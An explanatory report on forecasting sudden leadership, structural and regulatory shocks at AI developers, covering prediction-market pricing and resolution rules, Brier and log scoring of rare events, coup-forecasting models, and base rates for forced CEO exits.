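# Forecasting Sudden Institutional Shocks in AI Development

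## Institutional shocks and how forecasts of them are scored

In AI development, an institutional shock is a sudden change in who controls a developer, how it is legally structured, or what a government lets it do. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and a few governments decide what those companies may sell and to whom, so a single board meeting or ministerial order can redirect the field within days. Investors, regulators, customers and safety researchers want to know how likely such shocks are, and prediction markets, forecasting platforms and expert panels offer them probabilities. Those probabilities are hard to judge because the shocks are rare, and some common scoring methods give good and bad forecasts of rare events nearly the same score.

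The cases fall into three kinds. A company may lose or regain its leader, as when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. A company may reverse a decision about its structure or a public commitment, as when OpenAI gave up a plan on 5 May 2025 to take its business out of the control of its nonprofit parent. A government may suddenly act for or against a developer, as when the US defence secretary announced on 27 February 2026 that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk.

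Because the definition requires a shock to be sudden, it excludes changes whose dates anyone can look up, such as a succession that a board has planned for a year or a law with a published starting date, though these may change an institution just as much. The kinds of shock differ in how much history a forecaster can use. Thousands of companies have dismissed a chief executive, so a forecaster can count how often it happens, but hardly any government has blacklisted one of its own leading AI companies.

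### How opinions become a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens and a No share pays one dollar if it does not. A new contract has no price until offers for Yes and No add up to a dollar. For example, if one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, each receives a share and the contract has its first price. The site then displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell. If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40 cents, the page shows 37 cents as a 37% chance. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the page shows the price of the last trade, which may be old if the contract is rarely traded.

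Reading a price as a probability assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and that money has no time value. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of every Polymarket trade up to September 2026, states both assumptions explicitly. The second is a weakness for rare events with distant deadlines. Suppose a contract on a shock within a year trades at 3 cents. A trader who is sure the shock will not happen can pay 97 cents for a No share and get a dollar a year later, a return of about 3%, which a government bond may match without the risk. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is slightly too high.

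Forecasting platforms collect probabilities without asking anyone to stake money. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site's community prediction is the median of all forecasters' predictions on a question, with recent predictions weighted more heavily. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and the site averages its score over the question's lifetime. The community prediction beats most of the individuals who contribute to it, so Metaculus hides it during the opening period of many tournament questions to prevent forecasters from scoring well by copying it.

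One well-informed person can move a prediction market's price more easily than the median of a group's forecasts. If one forecaster in fifty hears that a board is about to act and raises their forecast to 90%, the median barely changes, but in a market the same person can keep buying until the price moves.

The organisers of an expert panel recruit specialists, ask them all the same questions, and usually report the median answer, sometimes after a round in which the panellists read each other's reasons. The result reflects the panellists' views at the time of the survey, and later news does not change it unless the organisers ask again.

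### What counts as the event

Each method needs a resolution rule that defines what counts as the event and which sources determine whether it happened. On Polymarket, the rule specifies the source, the end date and how to treat edge cases. Polymarket settles the contract by this rule, even if the contract's title suggests something different. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the contract pays out. Repeated disputes go to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token.

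A forecast that a chief executive will leave needs to define what counts as leaving and which date to use. Kalshi, a US exchange, has standard *Contract Terms and Conditions* for contracts on people leaving a post. They distinguish the dates when the departure is announced, the resignation is submitted, the departure takes effect, and the person actually stops doing the job. If the contract specifies none of these, the effective date counts. A temporary leave or a suspension does not count as leaving. If the person leaves and then comes back, Kalshi may settle on the first departure, and if the person dies in office, it may settle at the last fair price. The rule on death has surprised some traders. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, people who held Yes on a contract about Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had expected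 his death to pay out in full. Kalshi's chief executive replied that the posted rules had always included the exception, and the exchange reimbursed fees and net losses.

Exchanges have used at least three rules for contracts on a change of OpenAI's chief executive. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) covered the next permanent chief executive, not interim ones. The contract in *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*, a 2026 listing on the site of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, pays out on any change, including an interim appointment. Polymarket's contract, as copied in Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*, pays out if Altman stops serving "for any length of time", and an announcement is enough.

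In November 2023, Altman was out for less than a week, during which OpenAI had two interim chiefs. Under Polymarket's wording or the 2026 listing, the answer is Yes. Under Kalshi's 2023 wording, interim chiefs don't count, so the next permanent chief executive of OpenAI is Sam Altman. Two people with identical views of the company could therefore have given very different probabilities on these contracts and both been right.

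### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so events given a 3% chance should happen about 3 times in 100. Recall is the share of events that were preceded by a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event. Calculating recall or precision from probabilities requires a threshold above which a forecast counts as a warning, usually 50%. Accuracy, which Polymarket publishes about itself, uses the same threshold and counts a forecast as right if it was above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it didn't.

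Two other measures use the probability itself. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one of them for weather forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no events it reads:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, fᵢ is the forecast probability in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The log score is:

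Log score = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so fᵢ if the event came and 1 − fᵢ if it did not. The best possible value is 0 and all others are negative.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. Simpler scores lack this property, which causes problems for rare events. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, with a score equal to the probability placed on the actual result. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% does better, averaging 0.80. Accuracy has a related flaw. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a threshold score treats all forecasts on the same side of the threshold alike, so 0% and 3% count as the same forecast.

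If 100 company-years (for instance, ten developers over ten years) contain 3 shocks, a forecaster who always says 0% is right 97 times and has a recall of zero. Each missed shock adds 1 to the sum of squared errors and the other company-years add nothing, so the Brier score is 3/100, or 0.0300. A forecaster who always says 3% is also right 97 times with a recall of zero, but has a Brier score of (97 × 0.03² + 3 × 0.97²)/100, or 0.0291. The table adds three more forecasters. The threshold for counting a forecast as predicting a shock is 50% throughout.

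| Forecast | Right out of 100 | Recall | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 97 | 0 | 0.0300 | minus infinity |
| Always 0.1% | 97 | 0 | 0.0299 | −0.208 |
| Always 3% | 97 | 0 | 0.0291 | −0.135 |
| Always 7% | 97 | 0 | 0.0307 | −0.150 |
| 30% for ten company-years that include all 3 shocks, 0.1% for the other ninety | 97 | 0 | 0.0210 | −0.062 |

Accuracy can't distinguish a 3% forecast of a shock from a 0% forecast, because both count as predicting no shock. If shocks occur 3% of the time, the Brier score favors the 3% forecast, but by an average of only 0.0009. The difference is small because the Brier score uses squared error, which can't exceed 1. When a shock occurs, the 3% forecast is penalized 0.94 and the 0% forecast is penalized 1. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the shock approaches zero, so a single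 shock gives the 0% forecaster the worst possible score.

The row for 7% is stranger, because a forecaster who slightly more than doubles the true danger gets a worse Brier score than one who denies it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a true rate below one half, a flat 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true rate. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event that happens one time in ten. The Brier score favours the 0%, which Jewson calls "a disaster", and he concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score.

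That goes too far, since an honest forecast still gets the best Brier score on average. Serafini and colleagues consider the log score suited to tasks where overconfidence may lead to deaths, and say the Brier score may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous. Critics of the log score object to its heavy penalty for calling an event impossible when it then happens. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) responds that the score is good at exposing overconfident forecasts, and recommends it for events such as drought in the UK. In practice, the scorer also has to keep the penalty finite. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%, and Fan and colleagues raise any probability below 0.5% to 0.5%. A forecaster who wanted to say 0% gets −0.208 under the first limit and −0.164 under the second, so the size of the penalty depends partly on the limit the scorer chooses.

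A flat 3% forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which company to watch. The forecaster in the last row singled out ten company-years that included all three events. This improves both proper scores, but recall is still zero because no forecast reached 50%. With a threshold of 20%, recall becomes 3 out of 3, with a precision of 3 in 10. The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Under the formula in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, a 50% threshold suits someone for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed event, and a 20% threshold suits someone for whom a missed event is four times as bad. For most people with a stake in an AI developer, the lower threshold is surely closer to the right one.

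No score removes the problem of having few events. If the 100 company-years had contained one shock instead of three, a forecaster who always said 1% would have beaten the one who always said 3%, with a log score of −0.056 against −0.065. Serafini and colleagues quantified the problem for earthquakes by comparing two forecasts over 10,000 cells of space and time, one forecast three times as high as the other. When 2 to 12 cells were active, neither the Brier score nor the log score gave strong enough evidence to prefer either forecast.

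### Whether, when, and how it ends

A forecaster may be good at predicting whether a shock will come but poor at predicting when. Exchanges often list the same event with several deadlines, called a deadline ladder, which makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose traders put the chance that a chief executive leaves at 5% by the end of March and 20% by the end of December. These prices imply that if the executive leaves this year, there is a 25% chance (0.05/0.20) that it happens in the first quarter. A constant daily risk that produced the same 20% for the year would give 5.4% by the end of March, so the prices give some information about whether the executive will leave but almost none about when. Fan and colleagues use the log score partly because it splits exactly into these two parts, which squared error does not. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score for "it happens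 in the first quarter" is ln 0.20 for whether plus ln 0.25 for when.

Timing also complicates the scoring of a single question. "Will this chief executive leave before 2028?" can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the end. If a site averaged scores only over the days the question was open, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. An early departure would give an excellent average, and if none came, many good days would offset the bad early ones. Metaculus prevents this by counting the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a score of zero. A forecaster who was right about an early shock can therefore end up with a surprisingly low score.

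Forecasting how a crisis will end differs from forecasting the crisis itself. Kalshi opened its market on OpenAI's next permanent chief executive on 20 November 2023, three days after the dismissal, and Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* opened on 12 November 2026, the day the chipmaker announced that its chief executive had resigned. Prices on such contracts can show how well traders understood a crisis once it had begun, but not whether anyone predicted it. There are few possible outcomes, the candidates are known, and the answer may be days away, so the arithmetic of 3 in 100 no longer applies. Cases are still scarce, however. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*, treats the price on the evening before Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as a miss, but an outcome with an 11% chance should happen about one time in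 nine, and a single case cannot show that the price was wrong.

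## Base rates and risk models for sudden changes of leadership

Political scientists have tried for decades to forecast when governments will fall, and they have published enough results for outsiders to check their accuracy. They also have more cases to learn from than anyone who studies AI developers. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) presents one of the most fully documented models, built for a CIA-funded research programme.

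In this dataset, an irregular leadership change is one that breaks a state's own laws or conventions. A president who resigns because of mass protests leaves irregularly, unlike one who loses an election. The data covers up to 168 countries and includes 45 irregular changes between March 2001 and March 2014. Military coups accounted for about 35% of them and mass protests for 38%, with armed revolts making up most of the rest. Each observation is one country in one month, and an irregular change occurred in roughly one of every 600 of the approximately 26,000 country-months.

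### Separating who is at risk from when

Medical researchers use duration models to estimate how long patients survive after a diagnosis. These models normally assume that every subject will eventually have the event being studied, so a duration model of coups would assume that Sweden will eventually have one. A split-population model instead assumes that some countries are at risk and others are effectively immune. It estimates which countries belong to each group and how long those at risk go before a coup.

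Let π be the probability that a country is immune. For a country at risk, let f(t) be the probability of a fall t months after the previous one, and S(t) the probability of no fall by then. A period that ended in a fall contributes this to the likelihood, the quantity that the estimation maximises:

(1 − π) × f(t)

A period without a fall so far contributes:

π + (1 − π) × S(t)

The second expression has two terms because a country that has not had a sudden change of leadership may be immune, or it may be at risk and lucky so far. To forecast, Beger and colleagues multiply the probability that the country is at risk by the hazard, which is the chance that an at-risk country has such a change in the coming month given that it has not had one yet. For example, a country with an 80% chance of being at risk and a hazard of 1% has a 0.8% chance of a change that month. Over six such months, the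 chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.992⁶, or about 4.7%.

The risk equation uses slow-moving facts such as income per head and the general level of political terror. The timing equation mostly uses things that change from month to month, including counts of protests, threats and quarrels inside the government, which software extracts from news reports. In one of the models, Thailand's risk probability was 1 throughout, so every change in its forecast came from the timing equation.

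The estimation method labels a period as at risk only if it ended with the government falling, so a fragile government that has survived so far counts as immune in the data. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but know of no alternative.

A coup in Mali and a revolution in Ukraine have different causes, so the researchers fitted seven such models instead of one, each covering a different theme: the leader's own position, public discontent, structural instability, protest, contagion from neighbouring countries, internal conflict and finance. They fitted the models on data up to the end of 2009, used the next 28 months to weight them, and kept the last 23 months for testing. A model gets more weight if it was accurate and its predictions differ from the others'. The contagion model received 68% of the weight and the internal conflict model 29%, which left less than 1% for each of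 the other five.

In practice, the ensemble is close to a combination of just two models. Its weights were set using a period with only 11 events, so luck probably had a large effect on them. When Beger and colleagues combined the test months into years, the protest model ranked countries better than the ensemble did, although its weight in the ensemble was only 0.6%.

### How well the model did

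Given a random test month in which a leader fell and another in which none did, the ensemble assigns the first a higher probability 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), reflects only how well the ensemble ranks months by risk. Recall and precision also depend on the threshold for issuing a warning, which has to be far below 50% because the forecast probabilities are so low.

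| Period | Threshold | Events caught | Warnings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All months, 2001–2014 | 0.43% | 22 of 44 | 2,221 | 50% | 1.0% |
| All months, 2001–2014 | 1.6% | 4 of 44 | 81 | 9% | 4.9% |
| Test months, May 2012–March 2014 | 1.6% | 2 of 8 | 27 | 25% | 7.4% |
| Test period, grouped into years | 7.6% | 4 of 8 | 9 | 50% | 44% |

Beger and colleagues describe the model as having a recall of about 25% and a precision of about 50%, but the two figures cover different periods. The recall figure is for the test months, while the precision figure is for the whole period and counts a warning as correct if it fell within six months of an event. Under that rule, one event can make several monthly warnings for the same country count as correct. At the threshold that gave 50% precision, recall over the whole period was 9%. Under strict scoring, the model caught 2 events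 with 27 warnings in the test months. Even this slightly overstates its performance, because Beger and colleagues chose the threshold for each period after seeing which months contained events.

Grouping the months into years raises precision from 7.4% to 44%, partly because a year is more likely than a month to contain an event. In the test data, a fall was about 35 times as likely in a month with a warning as in an average month, and a little under 30 times as likely in a year with a warning as in an average year. The monthly and yearly warnings were therefore roughly as informative as each other, but only the yearly ones were right often enough to plan around.

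### Thailand, Yemen and the forecasts for 2014

Thailand's army took power on 22 May 2014. According to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the modellers' own blog, their forecast had ranked Thailand fourth in the world, with a 9% chance of an irregular change of leadership between April and September. A later version of the modellers' paper ranks it fifth, at 6%. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder ranked Thailand tenth in a separate list of coup forecasts.

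The forecast used data only up to March, but Beger and colleagues delivered it on 8 May, a day after Thailand's constitutional court had removed the prime minister. By then it was clear without a model that the country was in trouble. A reader of the blog asked whether the forecast implied a 91% chance of no irregular change. Andreas Beger confirmed that it did, and added that 9% was 50 times the base rate. That figure compares a six-month forecast with a monthly base rate. Over six months an average country had about a 1% chance, so the model put Thailand at about nine times the average, which is useful to know but much less impressive than 50 times. The reader then objected that anyone who reads *The Economist* could have drawn up a similar list, and that an event given a 9% chance was weak evidence that the model had succeeded.

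The reader suggested that a better test would be to check what had happened in all twenty listed countries by the end of the period. In the later version, the twenty highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, so a well-calibrated model should produce one hit among those countries. Ukraine and Bosnia, the top two at 28% and 19%, had no irregular change of leadership in those months.

Yemen was third, at 10%. Rebels took its capital in September 2014, just before the forecast period ended, but the president stayed in office until January 2015, when he resigned under their pressure. By then the modellers had issued new forecasts for January to June. The highest probability on that list was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso, and Yemen, which they had rightly identified as high-risk, was no longer among the top seven (Predictive Heuristics, *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)*, 2015). Some of the change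 in ranking came from changes they had made to the underlying data.

Stale data may have contributed, since the 2014 forecast came out five weeks into the period it covered. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe moving to new forecasts every month during 2015, with a delay of five days to two weeks.

### Later coup forecasts

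More recent systems mostly forecast coup attempts, using a list kept by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other insiders to unseat the executive. Unlike the category of irregular leadership changes, this definition excludes popular revolutions and includes failed attempts.

Beger and Ward made their 2020 forecasts with random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports a test on the years 2010 to 2019, which included 18 coup attempts. The AUC for any coup attempt was 0.81, about the same as for the older model's test months. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure that averages precision over all possible thresholds, was 0.047, compared with 0.012 for random guessing. The warnings were therefore about four times as good as chance,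 but roughly 19 in 20 were still false alarms.

Forecasts with low probabilities can still be useful. Beger and Ward's highest risk for 2017 was 12%, for Burundi. They explained in Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one attempt on average. Forecasters can give much higher probabilities for a whole region than for a single country. CoupCast, a system that began at the nonprofit One Earth Future and moved to the University of Central Florida in 2021, did this for Africa. According to The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?*, it put the chance of at least one attempt there at 69% for 2018 and 55.5% for 2019. There were no attempts in 2018. In 2019, soldiers tried to seize power in Gabon in the first week of January, and Sudan's army removed the president in April. Forecasting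 50% for both years would have earned a better Brier score than CoupCast's, 0.25 against 0.34, but two forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster by.

Human forecasters gave similar probabilities. Ninety-five people gave a final combined forecast of 28% on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, which had a six-month window. Madagascar's army then seized power in October 2025.

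Better statistical methods seem unlikely to improve forecasts much. The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012) reports on a tournament that compared several techniques. When the competitors had the same theory and data, most techniques gave much the same forecasts. These separated high-risk countries from the rest well but were poor at predicting rare instability two years ahead.

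### Why the date is harder than the risk

The causes of risk change slowly and are easy to measure. For example, LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* reports that countries with a coup in the past five years have a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. But the date of a sudden change of leadership depends on the decisions of a few people, or on many people deciding at once. Political scientists have given three reasons why outsiders can't predict those decisions.

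The simplest reason coups are hard to predict is that plotters keep their plans secret to avoid arrest. There is also a selection effect. The ruler can see the same public signs of a plot as the forecaster, and can dismiss the general behind it or buy him off. The plots that go ahead are therefore disproportionately the ones that gave no sign.

One reply is that a secret plot can grow out of a public quarrel. Protest leaders in Thailand had been appealing to the army to step in since December 2013, five months before it did, and the timing part of one of the seven models was rising in March. Secrecy also matters much less for mass protests, which produced more of the 45 irregular changes than coups did. The argument from secrecy still holds up well for classic coups, because public quarrels between governments and armies are common and most don't lead to a coup.

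The second argument is about bluffing and comes from research on war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that because war is destructive, two rivals who knew each other's strength and resolve would both do better with a deal that reflected the likely result. But each side gains from appearing stronger and more determined than it is, and war starts when one misjudges the other. Anything both can observe, such as the size of their armies, is already reflected in the offers they make, so it can't explain why one dispute ends in war and a similar one in a deal. The difference comes from private information, which in a statistical model ends up in the error term, the part the model leaves unexplained. The same reasoning applies to a ruler and a general, or to a board and a chief executive. An outsider learns little from a threat to resign if people who don't mean it would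 make the same threat.

Gartzke's argument covers only the last step, from dispute to fight, so it doesn't rule out forecasting which rivals will have a dispute. It also assumes that deals fail because of misjudgement. Some fail because one side can't trust the other to keep its word later, especially when power is shifting between them, and such a shift is often visible. Beger and colleagues summarise a theory of this kind by Milan Svolik, in which a dictator gradually gathers power and the elites around him grow more willing to risk a coup as the threat to them increases. But the elites can only partly observe what the dictator is doing, so some of the uncertainty Gartzke describes remains.

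Timur Kuran put forward the third argument after the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. He argued that people who hate a regime hide it, and that each will protest only once enough others do. In a group of ten citizens, the first might protest whatever happens, the second and third once two people are out, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. One person then protests and nobody follows. If the second citizen needed only one companion, that citizen would join, which would bring out the third, then the fourth, and eventually all ten. Beforehand, an observer would see one protester in either case, and the average citizen's threshold differs by only a tenth of a person.

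Kuran's critics replied that the causes of revolutions are visible long in advance. In 1986 the sociologist Randall Collins had argued in print, on geopolitical grounds, that the Soviet empire would decline over decades. That forecast gave hardly any indication of timing, so it is consistent with both Kuran's argument and the reply. A stronger objection is that somebody has to start a cascade, and the first protests are visible. The forecasts for Ukraine rose tenfold between November 2013 and the president's flight in February 2014. But many regimes tolerate small protests for years, so early protests also produce many false alarms. A cascade can also finish before a monthly model updates, as when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit within days of their chief executive's dismissal in November 2023.

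### How often boards force out a chief executive

Companies offer many more cases than countries do, but it is harder to say what happened in each. US law requires a listed company to report its chief executive's departure within four business days, but generally not the reason for it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022), outsiders "must read between the lines".

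Researchers have identified forced CEO departures in several ways, and their data give similar rates of about 3.2% to 3.6% a year. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, used a standard set of rules based on press reports, the executive's age and the time between the announcement and the departure. They found 879 forced exits in 27,708 years of CEO service at large and mid-sized US companies between 1993 and 2010, or 3.2% a year. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, had people read news coverage of 4,141 departures and classify them. They counted 870 dismissals for poor performance and 153 over personal conduct, which is about 3.6% a year if the number of companies is taken as 1,500 throughout. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) scores departures from 0 to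 10 on signs of pressure and treats 8 or more as forced. About a third of the 2,705 departures from the 3,000 largest US companies between 2017 and 2025 met that threshold, which is about 3.3% a year.

Datasets agree more closely on the total number of dismissals than on which exits were dismissals. When Gentry and colleagues compared their data with three earlier datasets, they found disagreement over whether an exit was a dismissal in 10% to 25% of cases. One dataset had classed Ray Irani's departure from Occidental Petroleum as voluntary because he was 75 and stayed on the board, even though large investors had been demanding change.

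Jenter and Lewellen estimate how many departures poor performance causes without classifying each one as forced or voluntary. They assume that the departure rate at companies with excellent share performance would occur anyway, and attribute any excess at weaker companies to performance. They estimate that poor performance causes 38% to 55% of all departures, or the departure of 4.4% to 6.4% of chief executives a year. This estimate is higher than the forced rate because it includes chief executives who left before anyone forced them out. It excludes dismissals over scandals or disagreements, which matter more for sudden shocks.

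Those dismissals cluster in time. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) counts 12 forced exits at S&P 500 companies in 2018, five of them connected with the #MeToo movement. In the previous five years, only one succession had resulted from personal conduct. The overall rate of forced exits also varies widely. exechange counted 48 in 2017 and 134 in 2024, so a forecast for 2024 based on the 2017 rate would have been too low by a factor of nearly three.

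### Predicting which chief executive will go

Poor share performance is the best-studied predictor of a chief executive's departure. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, about 8% of chief executives at the best-performing tenth of companies left in a given year for any reason, compared with about 18% at the worst-performing tenth. Boards react mainly to performance over the last three or four years. Misconduct at the company and campaigns by activist investors also raise the risk.

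The text of company disclosures helps a little in forecasting when a chief executive will leave. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) scores companies on how much staff disruption they disclose, leaving out passages about leadership. Across about 27,700 intervals between consecutive earnings calls, the chief executive left in about 2.5%. When the score was one standard deviation above average, the rate was 0.39 percentage points higher, or a little under 3%, so the score is a very weak warning sign for one company in one quarter.

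Zeng, Lu and Berkman report stronger results in *Predicting forced CEO turnover using machine learning*, where a machine-learning model substantially outperformed traditional models on data not used to train it. *CEO tenure* applies a duration model to 4,833 CEO terms, which lasted 7.6 years on average. It treats every executive as at risk of leaving, which is reasonable for departures of any kind because everyone eventually leaves. In a model of forced departures, it would be worth separating executives who are at risk from those who are immune, since some founders hold enough votes to block their own removal.

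### Seven developers, one year, one month

The figure of 3.2% a year gives a rough starting point for AI developers. Suppose a forecaster follows seven of them, and each has that chance of forcing out its leader, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.032)⁷ ≈ 0.20

For a named company in a named month it is:

1 − (1 − 0.032)^(1/12) ≈ 0.0027

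So the same assumption gives a 20% chance that some developer loses its leader this year and a 0.27% chance that a particular one does so next month. Rounding the base rate to 3% a year would change these to 19% and 0.25%. The choice of base rate matters more than the rounding, as these alternatives show.

| Base rate | Per year | At least one of seven in a year | A named company in a given month |
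|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal over personal conduct (Gentry and colleagues) | 0.5% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Forced exit after 17 or more years in office (Jenter and Lewellen) | 1.0% | 7% | 0.08% |
| Forced exit, all chief executives (Jenter and Lewellen) | 3.2% | 20% | 0.27% |
| Forced exit, 2024 only (exechange) | 4.5% | 27% | 0.38% |
| Departure for any reason (Jenter and Lewellen) | 11.7% | 58% | 1.0% |

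Independence is a doubtful assumption when forced exits come in waves, but it has little effect on this estimate. If half of all years had the 2017 rate and half had the 2024 rate, the chance that at least one of the seven developers would force out its leader in a given year would average 19.0%, compared with 19.4% under a constant rate with the same mean. The bigger effect is that two or three leaders would more often be forced out in the same year.

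At 3.2% a year, the seven companies together would have one forced exit every four or five years, so testing a forecaster on ten exits would take more than forty years. Even after a good warning, the probability for a given month would be low. The monthly warnings for governments multiplied the chance of a fall by about 35. If a model for companies gave equally informative warnings, a warning for a named company would mean about a 9% chance of a forced exit that month. Most people would read that as a forecast that no exit will happen, and they would usually be right.

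### Founders and unusual boards

All these rates come from listed US companies, most of which have dispersed shareholders and a board that answers to them. Several of the leading AI developers have been privately held for most of their history, with no daily share price, so the best-studied predictor is unavailable for them. Others have a founder in control, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Meta's board could not dismiss him without his consent, so he is close to immune in the terms of the split-population model.

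Large shareholdings can protect a leader even without a majority. Irani was reportedly Occidental's largest individual shareholder and had run it for 20 years. Gentry and colleagues interpret his exit as forced, but it was gradual. After investors turned against him, the company announced the change of leadership in October 2010, completed it the following May and made him executive chairman.

Jenter and Lewellen report that forced exits fall from 4.6% in an executive's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on. Earlier researchers took this decline as a sign of entrenchment, but Jenter and Lewellen argue that much of it comes from classification rules that tend to treat the departure of anyone near retirement age as voluntary. Departures caused by poor performance decline only from 7.0% to 5.3%. A long-serving founder who is still young and has no voting control may therefore face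 a higher risk of being forced out than 1.0%.

An unusual board can also raise the risk. In 2023 OpenAI's directors governed a nonprofit and had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. They could dismiss a chief executive even while the company was growing very fast, when a model based on share performance would put the risk of dismissal near its lowest. Samples of listed companies contain too few boards like this to estimate a rate.

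These differences don't cancel out neatly. If four of the seven developers had leaders whom nobody could remove, and the other three had the ordinary yearly risk of 3.2%, the chance of at least one forced exit in a year would fall from 20% to 9%. It would return to 20% if the yearly risk at each of those three were about 7%. Either assumption is defensible, so the base rate for this group is uncertain by at least a factor of two, even before accounting for current news.

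### How often ousted leaders come back

Chief executives are dismissed more often than former ones return. A University of North Carolina study, described in Fortune (2020), found 167 cases of a former chief executive returning to the post among the 6,429 people who led S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017. These cases (2.6%) include some people who had only stepped down to co-chief executive in between. Fortune's *Why boomerang CEOs aren't the worst option, according to new data* (2023) reports 35 reappointments since 2018 among the 3,000 largest US companies.

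Both figures are poor guides to whether a board will reinstate a chief executive it has just dismissed. The 2.6% is a share of all chief executives, including those who retired happily and those who had not yet left, so it is little help in estimating the chances for someone just forced out. In the 2023 data, returning executives had been away for an average of two years and four months, which is typical of a company that runs into trouble and brings back someone it trusts. Reversing a dismissal within a week is a different kind of event, and these counts include hardly any examples.

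## What market prices reveal about whether and when

Coup models and counts of dismissals rank risks fairly well but rarely identify the right month. Traders might do better, because they can react to news within minutes and bet on a particular week. Fan and colleagues tested this using all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026. By then, people were treating the prices as warnings. Dow Jones had announced that it would show Polymarket odds in *The Wall Street Journal*, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin had proposed them as leading indicators of security threats.

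The events in the study are strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and diplomatic meetings, and none concerns an AI developer. They resemble institutional shocks in that a few people decide them, often in private and without a publicly scheduled date.

### How much warning the prices gave

Fan and colleagues started from 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts. They kept those that resolved Yes and that a single news report could settle, and merged markets about the same event. Because Polymarket may pay out long after an event becomes public, they dated each event by the earliest report that met the resolution rule. An AI agent searched the web twice for that report, and a third search settled disagreements. They dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours, which left 208 unscheduled events. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates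 traders know in advance.

For each event, they followed the most heavily traded contract that resolved Yes, and counted the event as correctly predicted if the contract's price was at least 0.5. One day before the first report, 109 of the 193 unscheduled events with a contract trading (56%) were correctly predicted, as were all 51 central-bank decisions. A week before, the shares were 43% for unscheduled events and 98% for central-bank decisions. The share for unscheduled events rose to 64% six hours before the first report and 78% one minute before. Some of that late rise may reflect earlier reports that traders had seen but the searches missed.

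Other studies of central banks support the high figure. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) reports that Kalshi's forecasts on the day before US Federal Reserve meetings had a perfect record. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares Polymarket with the firm's own forecasters on 25 central-bank meetings, which it calls an ideal setting. The meetings are a reasonable test for ranking two forecasters but a poor way to learn how either would handle a surprise, because everyone knows the date of each decision and there are only three possible outcomes.

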